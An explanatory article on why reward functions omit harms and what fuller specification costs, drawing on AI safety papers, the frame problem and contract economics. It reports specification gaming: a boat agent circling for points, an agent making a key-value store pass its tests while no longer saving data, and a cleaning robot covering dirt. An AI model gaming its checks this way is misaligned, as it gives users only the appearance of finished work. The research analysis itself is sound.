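# The cost of fully specifying reward functions so that an AI agent avoids unintended side effects

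## What must a reward function say, and what counts as a side effect?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns to act by collecting rewards. A reward function sets these rewards by giving a number to each state of the agent's surroundings, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. Designers usually write the function with a task in mind, such as carrying a box or cleaning a floor. The agent is then indifferent to whatever the function leaves out. If it damages something the designer cared about but did not mention, researchers call the damage a negative side effect. A fuller reward function could prevent the damage, but writing, checking and repairing one takes human effort, money and information (the specification cost). Much of the research on side effects is aimed at reducing that cost.

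The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The textbook section *Decision Processes* defines it with four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions, the dynamics (the probability that an action in a state leads to each possible next state), and the reward function. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its return is the sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if its expected return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's.

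The textbook gives the example of Sam, who each weekend either parties or relaxes. Partying gives more immediate reward, whether Sam is healthy (10 against 7) or sick (2 against 0). But a sick Sam has only a 10% chance of recovering if he parties, against 50% if he relaxes, and with γ at 0.8 the optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. An optimal policy can therefore give up reward now for more reward later, but it cannot give up reward for something the reward function omits. Whether Sam infects the other guests, for example, does not affect which policy is optimal.

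Now take a robot that earns 10 points for reaching a door and loses 1 point for every step. The short route takes 4 steps and runs straight through a vase. The long route takes 6 steps and goes around it. Ignoring discounting, the return is

10 × (door reached) − 1 × (steps) − p × (vases broken),

where p is whatever penalty the designer has attached to a broken vase.

| Penalty p | Short route, vase broken | Long route, vase intact | Optimal route |
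|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | short |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | short |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | long |

Leaving a feature out of the reward function is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a designer who never thought about vases ends up with the first row. With that weight, the robot would take the shortcut however many vases it broke. The second row shows that a penalty for breaking the vase prevents this only if it exceeds the 2 points that the shortcut saves.

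Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the vase the standard example. Their agent has to move a box across a room, a vase of water stands in its path, and the reward covers only the box. A designer can easily penalise any particular side effect they foresee, for example by subtracting points if the vase falls. But the agent might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every possible disruption. They also note that even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption to anything the reward function leaves out.

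*Social Impact*, another section of the same textbook, describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but may be unable to avoid running over ants if it works outdoors. So a designer who has listed every living thing in the robot's way must still decide how to weigh harm to each one against a late delivery.

### Drawing the line around side effects

A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that the task did not require. Researchers define the term differently. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, counts any change that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, so a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shop has caused a side effect even if the door is the only way out. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, by Klassen and McIlraith, calls changes that occur in every plan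 that reaches the goal *necessary* side effects and contrasts them with discretionary ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), also includes unavoidable harm, such as a self-driving car splashing pedestrians when every road to its destination has puddles. The choice of definition makes little difference to the designer, since somebody still has to decide how bad the splash is to judge whether the trip is worth making.

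It is also impossible to tell whether a change is harmful from the change alone. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that still has a screwdriver when it finishes its work, which is convenient for the robot's next job but a nuisance for anyone else who needs it. They let those affected by the change judge whether it is harmful.

As for how bad a harm is, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure it against the value the designer would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. A robot that merely knocks over a vase lands below that line, which makes its performance detrimental, though hardly catastrophic. (On the same measure, a robot that breaks a cheap vase while delivering a valuable box may still leave its owner better off. The side effect is real all the same.)

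### The task and everything else

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides what the designer wants into a task reward and an environment reward. The task reward covers getting the job done, and the environment reward covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the job is. In the example above, the 10 points for the door and the penalty for each step belong to the task reward, and the penalty on the vase is a small part of the environment reward.

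Lindner and colleagues consider the environment reward much more prone to error. This is partly because people build an agent to get something done, so they are already thinking about what the task involves, whereas the environment reward has to cover everything else that could happen and that somebody would mind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) adds that these preferences are easy to forget because the world already satisfies them. In the paper's example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vases. The vases have always been intact because Alice walks around them without thinking, so nothing in the room reminds her that she wants them unbroken.

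If people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, then most of the environment reward amounts to a list of things to leave alone, and an impact penalty, which penalizes large changes of any kind, might replace that list. But the rest of the environment reward can require action. In one of Shah and colleagues' test environments, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery. The human wants the train to keep running, but the robot's instructions mention only a door, so a robot that leaves the train alone lets it stop.

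Some of what a designer wants doesn't fit neatly into either half. People mostly set tasks for the sake of their downstream consequences. A doctor cures a patient so that the patient can go back to work, see friends and live another thirty years. Lindner and colleagues observe that in all but simple tasks nobody can assign a reward to every such consequence, so the ones left out get zero. That is often harmless for an agent that only maximises its task reward, because the patient goes back to work whether or not the reward function has an entry for it. It starts to matter when the designer adds a penalty on change, because the patient's recovery is also a change, and some penalties then reward the agent for offsetting, which means undoing the good it has just done.

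Marklund and colleagues assume that a person, given enough time, could write out their own preferences as a program. Until they do, they are uncertain which program it would be, which the paper calls *specification uncertainty*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, so the agent always maximises a proxy reward, an approximation of the function that would capture everything. Both statements can be true if writing the program would take longer than anyone has. Together they treat the problem as one of labour, which is a generous assumption because a person who has never considered some possible outcome may have no settled preference about it to write down.

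### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed a similar problem in logic-based AI, which they called the frame problem. The difficulty was to describe what an action does without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

*The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two formulas. One states that an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour, and the other that an object is in a given place after someone moves it there. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden. In classical logic, the formulas imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Two further formulas, known as frame axioms, fill this gap by stating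 that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position.

Two extra axioms are easy to write, but M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs its own axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. Suppose a household robot has 20 actions and its designer tracks 50 facts about the house, which makes 1,000 pairs. If each action changes two facts, 40 formulas describe those changes and the other 960 state which facts stay the same. Each new fact can add up to 20 more. *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), a workshop abstract, describes writing all these axioms for a general database of common sense as infeasible. It adds that writing them must be unnecessary, because people routinely describe actions to one another without mentioning what stays the same.

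Logicians eventually replaced the 960 axioms with the common sense law of inertia, a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This required new kinds of logic, because the law has an open-ended set of exceptions (moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, for example) and in classical logic a new formula can never cancel an old conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

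*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explicitly compares the side effects problem to the frame problem. In both, the designer has to deal with everything that an action does not, or should not, affect. But the frame problem is about predicting what will happen to the vase, while the side effects problem is about whether that matters. A robot that had solved the frame problem perfectly would still take the short route, even though it could predict that doing so would break the vase.

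This limits what reward designers can borrow from work on the frame problem. A program predicting the effects of an action can assume that anything not known to change stays the same. That is usually true, and when it isn't, the program can inspect the object and correct its beliefs. Klassen and McIlraith note that solutions to the frame problem typically minimised change in the program's model of the world, and that a cautious planner could minimise change in the world itself. But people welcome some changes, and a program cannot tell which ones by inspecting the changed object.

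A reward function on states needs at most 50 weights for fifty facts, however many actions the robot has, rather than an entry for every pair of action and fact. This holds only if the designer's likes and dislikes simply add up, and often they do not. A puddle on the floor, for example, matters far more next to a live socket. If any two facts can interact like this, there are 1,225 pairs to consider on top of the 50 weights. The example also assumes that the list of facts is given. In a logical model the modeller decides which facts exist, but nobody supplies a list of everything in a real house that someone might mind losing. Klassen and colleagues suspect that this is why research on classical planning overlooked the issue for so long. People built the planning domains by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols to represent a side effect.

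### Harm with other causes

Many harms do not come from what the reward function omits. Lindner and colleagues blame the reward function for a side effect only if it would still occur when an oracle supplied the optimal policy for that function exactly as the designer wrote it. The broken vase meets this test because a robot that planned better would still take the shortcut. Amodei and colleagues give an example that fails it, in which a cleaning robot sticks a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. The robot's reward function may be faultless. The harm comes from trial and error during learning, a problem researchers study as *safe exploration*. Amodei and colleagues also treat distributional shift as a separate problem, as when habits an agent learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

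Reward hacking is more closely related to side effects. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its own vision, and an oracle would recommend doing so. Lindner and colleagues therefore count such exploits as side effects. Amodei and colleagues treat them separately, with good reason, because reward hacking occurs when the designer has described the task badly, whereas the box-moving robot breaks the vase even though its task was described well.

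The remaining cause of side effects is an agent's ignorance of its surroundings, the main concern of Saisubramanian and colleagues. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and wouldn't move. The rule against hitting obstacles was what people wanted, but the cars did not know that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. A later update added that knowledge. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. Adding a penalty for vacuuming hair would not have helped, because the robot could not tell hair from dust.

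Other cases are harder to assign. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute the car's splashing to the limited scope of its model, but a car that minimises travel time would splash pedestrians even if it knew exactly how this affected them, so by the oracle test the reward function is flawed too. The robot vacuum in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house needed both a way to recognise the mess and a reward function that gave it a reason to stop.

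## What does an omission cost, and when is another term worth writing?

A designer who cannot list every possible harm has to decide where to stop, a problem economists have studied in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party owes the other in every possible circumstance. Almost no real contract is complete in this sense. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

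Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function as a contract between a designer and a machine, and find that reward functions and contracts have gaps for much the same reasons. Sometimes nobody thought of the case, which is how most side effects arise. In other cases someone decided that the drafting or engineering would cost too much. Courts cannot enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify, and designers cannot use a reward that no known technique can teach to the machine. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and to revise the terms then.

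When the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, the designer is in the position of an employer, even though a hired worker has interests of her own and a machine has only the goal its designer gave it. In both cases, each side does well by its own measure at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, designers have to choose which gaps to leave in the reward.

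### The price of a clause

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) attributes gaps in contracts to the cost of describing things. Its model predicts two kinds of gap. A contract leaves *discretion* when it does not describe the agent's behaviour in enough detail, and it is *rigid* when the agent's duties do not change enough with the circumstances.

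A closely related paper, Battigalli and Maggi's *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (2000), illustrates the idea with airport security. The principal wants a guard to check a passenger's passport if and only if the passenger has a moustache, and to search a bag if and only if it is red. Each description of an event or an action costs c to write, so "check the passport" costs c and "check the passport if and only if the passenger has a moustache" costs 2c. Leaving a task out of the contract costs nothing to write, but the guard's interests always conflict with the principal's, so he does the wrong thing wherever the contract gives no instruction.

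Suppose that handling one passenger's passport correctly creates a surplus of S, which is the benefit to the principal minus the trouble to the guard. Suppose also that the passenger has a moustache with probability p, which is at least one half. If the contract covers only this passenger, the conditional clause yields S − 2c, the unconditional clause yields pS − c, and silence yields zero. When c is $10, the best choice depends on S and p as follows.

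| Surplus S | Probability p | "Always check" | "Check if moustache" | Silence | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 70% | $46 | $60 | $0 | conditional |
| $80 | 90% | $62 | $60 | $0 | unconditional |
| $8 | 90% | −$2.80 | −$12 | $0 | silence |

Adding the condition is worthwhile only if (1 − p)S is greater than c. With a surplus of $80, the probability of the exception must be greater than one in eight. The middle row is a case of rigidity, where the guard pointlessly checks one passenger in ten because writing the exception would cost more than those checks. A flat penalty for moving a vase is rigid in the same way. It is easy to write, but it penalizes the agent even for moving a vase that blocks a fire exit.

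Writing down a contract term is only a small part of its cost. Scott and Triantis (2006) list the costs of anticipating future states of the world, calculating the best outcome in each, and providing for the improbable ones. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, models the cost of thinking, with parties who use heuristics and leave the contract incomplete.

The effort of writing a term is spread over all the times it is used. In Battigalli and Maggi's *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (2008), the parties to a contract can write a conditional clause once, issue a new unconditional instruction whenever circumstances change, or start with a simple clause and replace it with a conditional one later. Conditional clauses work best when circumstances change often and the relationship lasts. The third approach could explain why many supply contracts in the American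 natural gas industry gained more conditional clauses over the years. Designers who patch a reward function after each surprise add terms to it in much the same way.

### Paying before or after the event

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asks when a law's content should be decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what is forbidden before anyone drives, while a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, leaves a court to decide afterward. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would decide and courts have to decide case after case.

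The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs $5,000 to write and $10 per case to apply, and a standard costs $500 to write and $100 per case, the rule becomes cheaper after 50 cases. A rule is worth writing for a common hazard but may not be for a rare one. Kaplow treats how detailed a law should be as a separate choice, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

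Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2023) found that even arbitrarily small costs of writing make the best contract coarse, meaning that it lumps different outcomes together. In their *Contractibility Design* (2025), the principal may also face costs after the event, such as producing evidence that the agent broke the contract. Even when these later costs are large, the best contract is complete. The timing of costs therefore matters a good deal, and for a reward function settled in advance, nearly all of them come up front.

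A designer who watches the agent and corrects it is using something closer to a legal standard. This helps because people often recognise a bad result more easily than they can describe it beforehand. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the example of a company that sees the need for human approval only after its software agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. The company can absorb one bad refund, but where the damage is permanent, a correction can only prevent later damage. Legal standards also restrain people before they act, because a driver can predict roughly what speed a court would call too fast and wants to avoid the fine. A reward maximiser has no such reason to hold back unless the designer supplies one.

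### When the agent looks for the gaps

Whether another term is worth writing depends heavily on how the agent acts when the reward function omits a harm. In an invented example, a designer faces 10,000 possible harms, each of which would cost $10,000. The k-th most likely harm has a probability of 0.1/k, so the first has a 10% chance of happening and the hundredth a 0.1% chance. Writing a term that rules out one harm costs $50.

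The expected cost of the k-th harm is $10,000 × 0.1/k, or $1,000/k. A term is worth writing as long as this is at least $50, which holds through the twentieth harm, where the designer breaks even.

| Terms written | Cost of writing | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $9,788 | $9,788 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $6,190 | $7,190 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,600 | $9,600 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

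The designer does best to leave 9,980 harms out of the reward function, even though together they make up 63% of the original expected harm, because each is too unlikely to justify spending $50 to specify it.

This assumes that omitted harms occur at random. Suppose instead that 1% of the omitted effects raise the agent's reward, perhaps by saving it time, and that the agent searches well enough to find them. About 100 harms then occur for certain, and the loss is about $1 million, roughly 160 times the $6,190 that the designer had accepted. The original probabilities hardly matter any more. The agent will cause even the last harm on the list, which had one chance in 100,000 of happening by accident, if doing so raises its reward.

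The value of another term changes too. Any omitted harm now has at least a 1% chance of occurring, so a term against it is worth at least $100, twice what it costs. A designer who was right to stop at 20 terms should now write all 10,000, for $500,000, unless there is some way to tell which hundred the agent would exploit. Terms against only those would cost $5,000, so the other $495,000 comes from not knowing which ones they are.

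Both the 1% and the $50 are made up, and the hours a real term takes would have to be measured by experiment. It is better established that an agent can gain reward from some omissions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that an imperfect proxy leaves some way to raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The proof doesn't show how common such opportunities are or how easily an agent finds them.

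Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that exploited an omission in its task specification. Its task was to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent made the store six times as fast, and it passed every correctness test, but the store no longer saved the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could recompute them whenever a test needed them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep what its users give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to.

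### Terms that make things worse

An extra term can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw here on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, mechanics paid for each completed repair have a reason to recommend repairs that the car does not need.

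A self-driving car poses the same difficulty. Its designer can easily reward a fast arrival but can hardly measure whether the car makes room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed then makes the car less courteous, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may have to reward speed less than is possible.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the related mistake of rewarding a step towards the goal as though it were the goal. In its main example, the agent gets a very large reward for reaching the goal but then earns nothing for a long time. A designer might well add a reward for the intermediate step to be helpful. Even if that reward is comparatively small, the agent can earn a higher average by staying at that step, so it never goes on to the goal.

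Designers can also respond to gaps by rewarding the agent for something broader. Economists have found that when a contract cannot cover everything, it can be best to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision, including those nobody foresaw. For a program that labels photographs on a social network, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether designers should also reward growth of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on all of these measures, but a reward for correct labels might have counted it as one more error. The broader reward would catch some harms that nobody listed, but it would still miss harms to people whose anger does not hurt the company.

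### Why omissions can become unboundedly costly

In the example of the 10,000 harms, only some of the omitted harms happened to increase the agent's reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent can eventually gain reward by sacrificing anything its reward function omits, because the things people care about compete for the same resources.

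The model describes the world by L attributes, and a person's true utility U rises with each of them. In the example of a website that recommends content, the four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

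The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that increases with J of the L attributes, where J < L, and omits the rest. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

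That might be tolerable if the floors are high. The main theorem covers low floors. It assumes that for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means roughly that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state remains both possible and acceptable. Under this assumption, for any incomplete proxy and any u, full optimisation drives true utility to u or lower, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

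The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy value, which exists because the set of acceptable states is compact. From there the robot can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes, reaching a possible state with a higher proxy value. This new state cannot be acceptable, because its proxy value is higher than that of any acceptable state. So a robot that raises the proxy value far enough must end up in an unacceptable state.

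Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate amounts for each attribute, and each extra unit of an attribute must always use at least some minimum amount of resources. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility gained from a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. Finally, sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must approach zero. Economists assume such diminishing returns for most goods.

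Two features are enough to show the effect. Let x be the tidiness of a house and y the condition of its furniture, with

U = 10 − 2^(4 − x) − 2^(4 − y) and x + y ≤ 8.

The house starts at x = 2 and y = 6, and the reward mentions only tidiness.

| Tidiness x | Furniture y | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 8 | 0 | −6.06 |
| 10 | −2 | −54.02 |
| 12 | −4 | −246.00 |

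At first the robot does what its owner hoped, and a tidier house is worth a little wear on the furniture. By the third row the gain has gone, and each step after that leaves the owner worse off by several times as much as the one before. The reward rises throughout, so it gives the designer no warning. Chatbot developers call this pattern over-optimisation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the true objective first improving and then getting worse as training pushes the proxy up.

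Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their recommendation example. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. Whichever two attributes the designer includes in the reward function, users eventually end up worse off than at the start.

In the contract models, each extra clause prevents its own harm. Under the theorem, however, a designer who has mentioned nine attributes out of ten gets no better guarantee in the limit than one who has mentioned only one, because the tenth can still fall indefinitely. The theorem doesn't establish how much the designer would have to convey to prevent this, but Marklund and colleagues bound that amount in bits.

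### When the theorem does not apply

The loss cannot be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes have a floor. If the furniture in the example could not fall below 2, the robot would stop at the third row and leave the owner exactly as well off as before. A vase can break only once, so if the reward leaves out only vases, the loss is at most their value. In the recommendation example, if no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of two of them, the system ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the other two. That gives a utility of 14.1, compared with a best possible utility of 20.

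Nor does the theorem hold if the person doesn't mind the trade. With U = x + y in place of the formula above, every exchange of furniture for tidiness leaves utility at 8, however far it goes. The set of acceptable states is then an endless strip and is not compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever compactness fails for some level u, at least one incomplete proxy lets the robot optimise fully while true utility keeps returning to u or higher. (Their result doesn't tell the designer which proxy that is.)

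The theorem also applies only if the attributes compete. If tidying used nothing that the furniture needs, the robot would gain nothing by wearing the furniture out, and a sofa left out of the reward function would be about as safe as it was without the robot. Finally, the theorem describes the limit of optimisation. A robot that runs out of ability or time at the second row leaves its owner better off, and the theorem doesn't estimate how soon the decline begins.

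### Two remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer writes a proxy that gives the true utility of the mentioned attributes when the others stay at those values. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so over-optimisation cannot happen.

In the two-feature house, however, this remedy does not help the owner. The starting state already uses all the resources, so with the furniture fixed at 6, tidiness must stay at 2. The robot cannot move to the second row, which the owner would have welcomed. The robot can help only if there are spare resources or if the designer has mentioned several attributes that it can trade against one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged.

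Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose instead that the designer check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because a sufficiently bad robot could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before the next check. The safest policy would then be to switch the robot off at once. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, one that reduces unmentioned attributes only as much as needed to increase the proxy reward.

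With an efficient robot, the designer should include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivities, which are those where a unit of resources currently does the most good. Any increase in the proxy then also raises true utility, as long as the robot stays close enough to the current state. When the robot nears the edge of that region, the designer chooses again. The guarantee therefore depends on how much the robot can change the world between checks. In the house, tidiness starts out far more sensitive than furniture, and the two become equal at x = 4, where the robot should stop. A designer who checks each time tidiness has risen by 2 can stop the robot at that point, but one who waits until it has risen by 6 will find that true utility has fallen to −6.06.

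Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step the designer mentions only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot trades between them while holding everything else fixed. If utility has diminishing returns and the constraint is convex (any mixture of two possible states is also possible), this process leads to the best possible state. For the recommendation site, that state has 5 of each attribute.

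Mentioning only two attributes at a time, however many there are, keeps the message to the robot short but leaves the designer with nearly all of the work, now as monitoring instead of drafting. To find the most and least sensitive attributes, the designer has to know how every attribute is doing and how much it matters at the moment. The designer must also notice when an attribute that nobody had thought about begins to fall, and the robot must not interfere with the corrections.

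### What human contracts borrow

Employers do not monitor their workers in this way, and their contracts are full of gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why this usually works by replacing the robot in Amodei and colleagues' vase example with a hired worker. Her contract pays her for each box she moves across the room and does not mention vases. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, or lose her job or reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed.

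Lawyers call such unwritten duties *implied terms*. They come from courts and custom, and both parties can predict most of them before signing. The employer can therefore leave the vases out of the contract, and the worker can count on not having to finish the job if the employer locks her out. An implied term would also have covered the key-value store, since no human engineer would need to be told that it must store data.

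Unwritten duties need enforcement. In the repeated version of Battigalli and Maggi's model, an informal agreement saves the cost of writing, and the threat of a later penalty enforces it. This works only if the parties care enough about the future. Even then, the unwritten part tends to cover the tasks the agent minds least, because the agent is least tempted to shirk them.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that users typically create a language-model agent for a single task and then discard it, so sanctions against the individual agent have no effect. In Battigalli and Maggi's model, an agent that gave no weight to the future would not keep unwritten promises, so the principal would have to put every duty in writing.

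Some evidence suggests that language models do not make up for omissions by themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and carried them out. The agents left out contingencies they could easily have put into words, got less value from their contracts than a simple program that makes concessions, and broke their agreements when it was convenient. They were bargaining for themselves, though, and an assistant working for its own user may behave differently.

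Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that an agent would need a substitute for courts and conscience. It would have to predict whether the community around it would condemn an action in the circumstances, and its reward would have to give negative weight to actions that it expects people to condemn. The negative weight would discourage those actions, as guilt and shame do in people.

They consider writing the norms themselves into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, but it matters a great deal if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

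Predicting norms also differs from learning one person's preferences. A worker who has no idea whether her employer likes the vase still knows that people do not break one another's property. A single norm like this saves a great deal of specification, because it protects thousands of objects even if nobody has told the agent how much their owners value them.

The designer would still have to choose a weight large enough to exceed whatever the agent could gain by breaking a norm, just as the penalty for the vase had to exceed the 2 points that the shortcut saved. The prediction is also a proxy, so an agent that searches hard enough for reward will tend to find actions that its model of the community wrongly classifies as acceptable. Those mistakes are most likely where there is the least custom to go on, among actions that no human worker has ever been able to take.

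## How much work is it to write rewards by hand?

The calculation with 10,000 possible harms used an assumed cost of $50 to write each term. The actual cost depends on how designers work, and nearly all of them use trial and error.

A designer starts with a reward function, usually a weighted sum of a few measurements such as progress, speed and collisions, and trains an agent on it. The designer watches the agent or looks at its scores, notices something wrong, adds a penalty or changes a weight, and trains again, repeating this until the agent's behaviour looks satisfactory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had used some version of this loop.

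OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of the kind of surprise that makes designers revise a reward. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

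Once a designer has seen the boat going in circles, the fairly obvious fix is to reward progress along the course instead of hitting targets. But an agent rewarded for progress might still ram another boat whenever that saved time, and a designer watching it win the race could easily overlook the collision.

The loop can catch a side effect only if it happens during testing and shows up in whatever the designer looks at. Choosing harder tests doesn't reliably make this happen. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an algorithm that picks the next driving scene for testing a reward function. In experiments with a simulated designer, its choices led to better reward functions than scenes picked at random or for their difficulty. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including a road with only two other cars where the self-driving car crashed.

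### One turn of the loop

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a single round of patching a reward in a world small enough to check completely. A cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt, each of which it can carry to the bin or cover with a rug. The reward rises by one point whenever a cheap sensor stops detecting dirt on a square, whether the square is clean or covered. The trained robot covered two patches and carried none to the bin.

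Osei then subtracted 2 points for every patch the robot covered, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. Covering a patch now loses a point overall (+1 − 2). The new robot never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches, but it finished the run holding a third patch, which the second penalty was meant to prevent. Discounting may have contributed, because at a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a 2-point penalty 14 steps away weighs slightly less than the 1 point the robot gets now for picking up the dirt.

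The penalties did not work without 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's results moved back towards their earlier level.

Osei proves that in this world the sensor's total always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised events, so the two penalties account for the whole gap between the proxy and the true goal. The proof works because dirt that disappears from the sensor's view can only be under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's hands. Osei could list every possibility because the world was Osei's own design, but in a real kitchen the robot could also push the dirt somewhere not on the list, such as under the fridge.

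### Experts with four numbers to choose

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people design rewards this way. All the participants had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour and received $40.

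The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, in which the agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only where the food is and only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty again. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The participants knew the goal, and a simple correct answer was to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, which every algorithm they could choose was able to learn from.

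Almost all participants (97%) wrote a more elaborate reward function to guide the agent. On average they tried 4.1 reward functions, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task, so an agent following it perfectly would do something other than what the designer intended. One participant chose a reward of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number is a plausible grade for its situation, but the agent maximizes their total over 200 steps. The optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink until the end, collecting 0.3 at every step while staying hungry.

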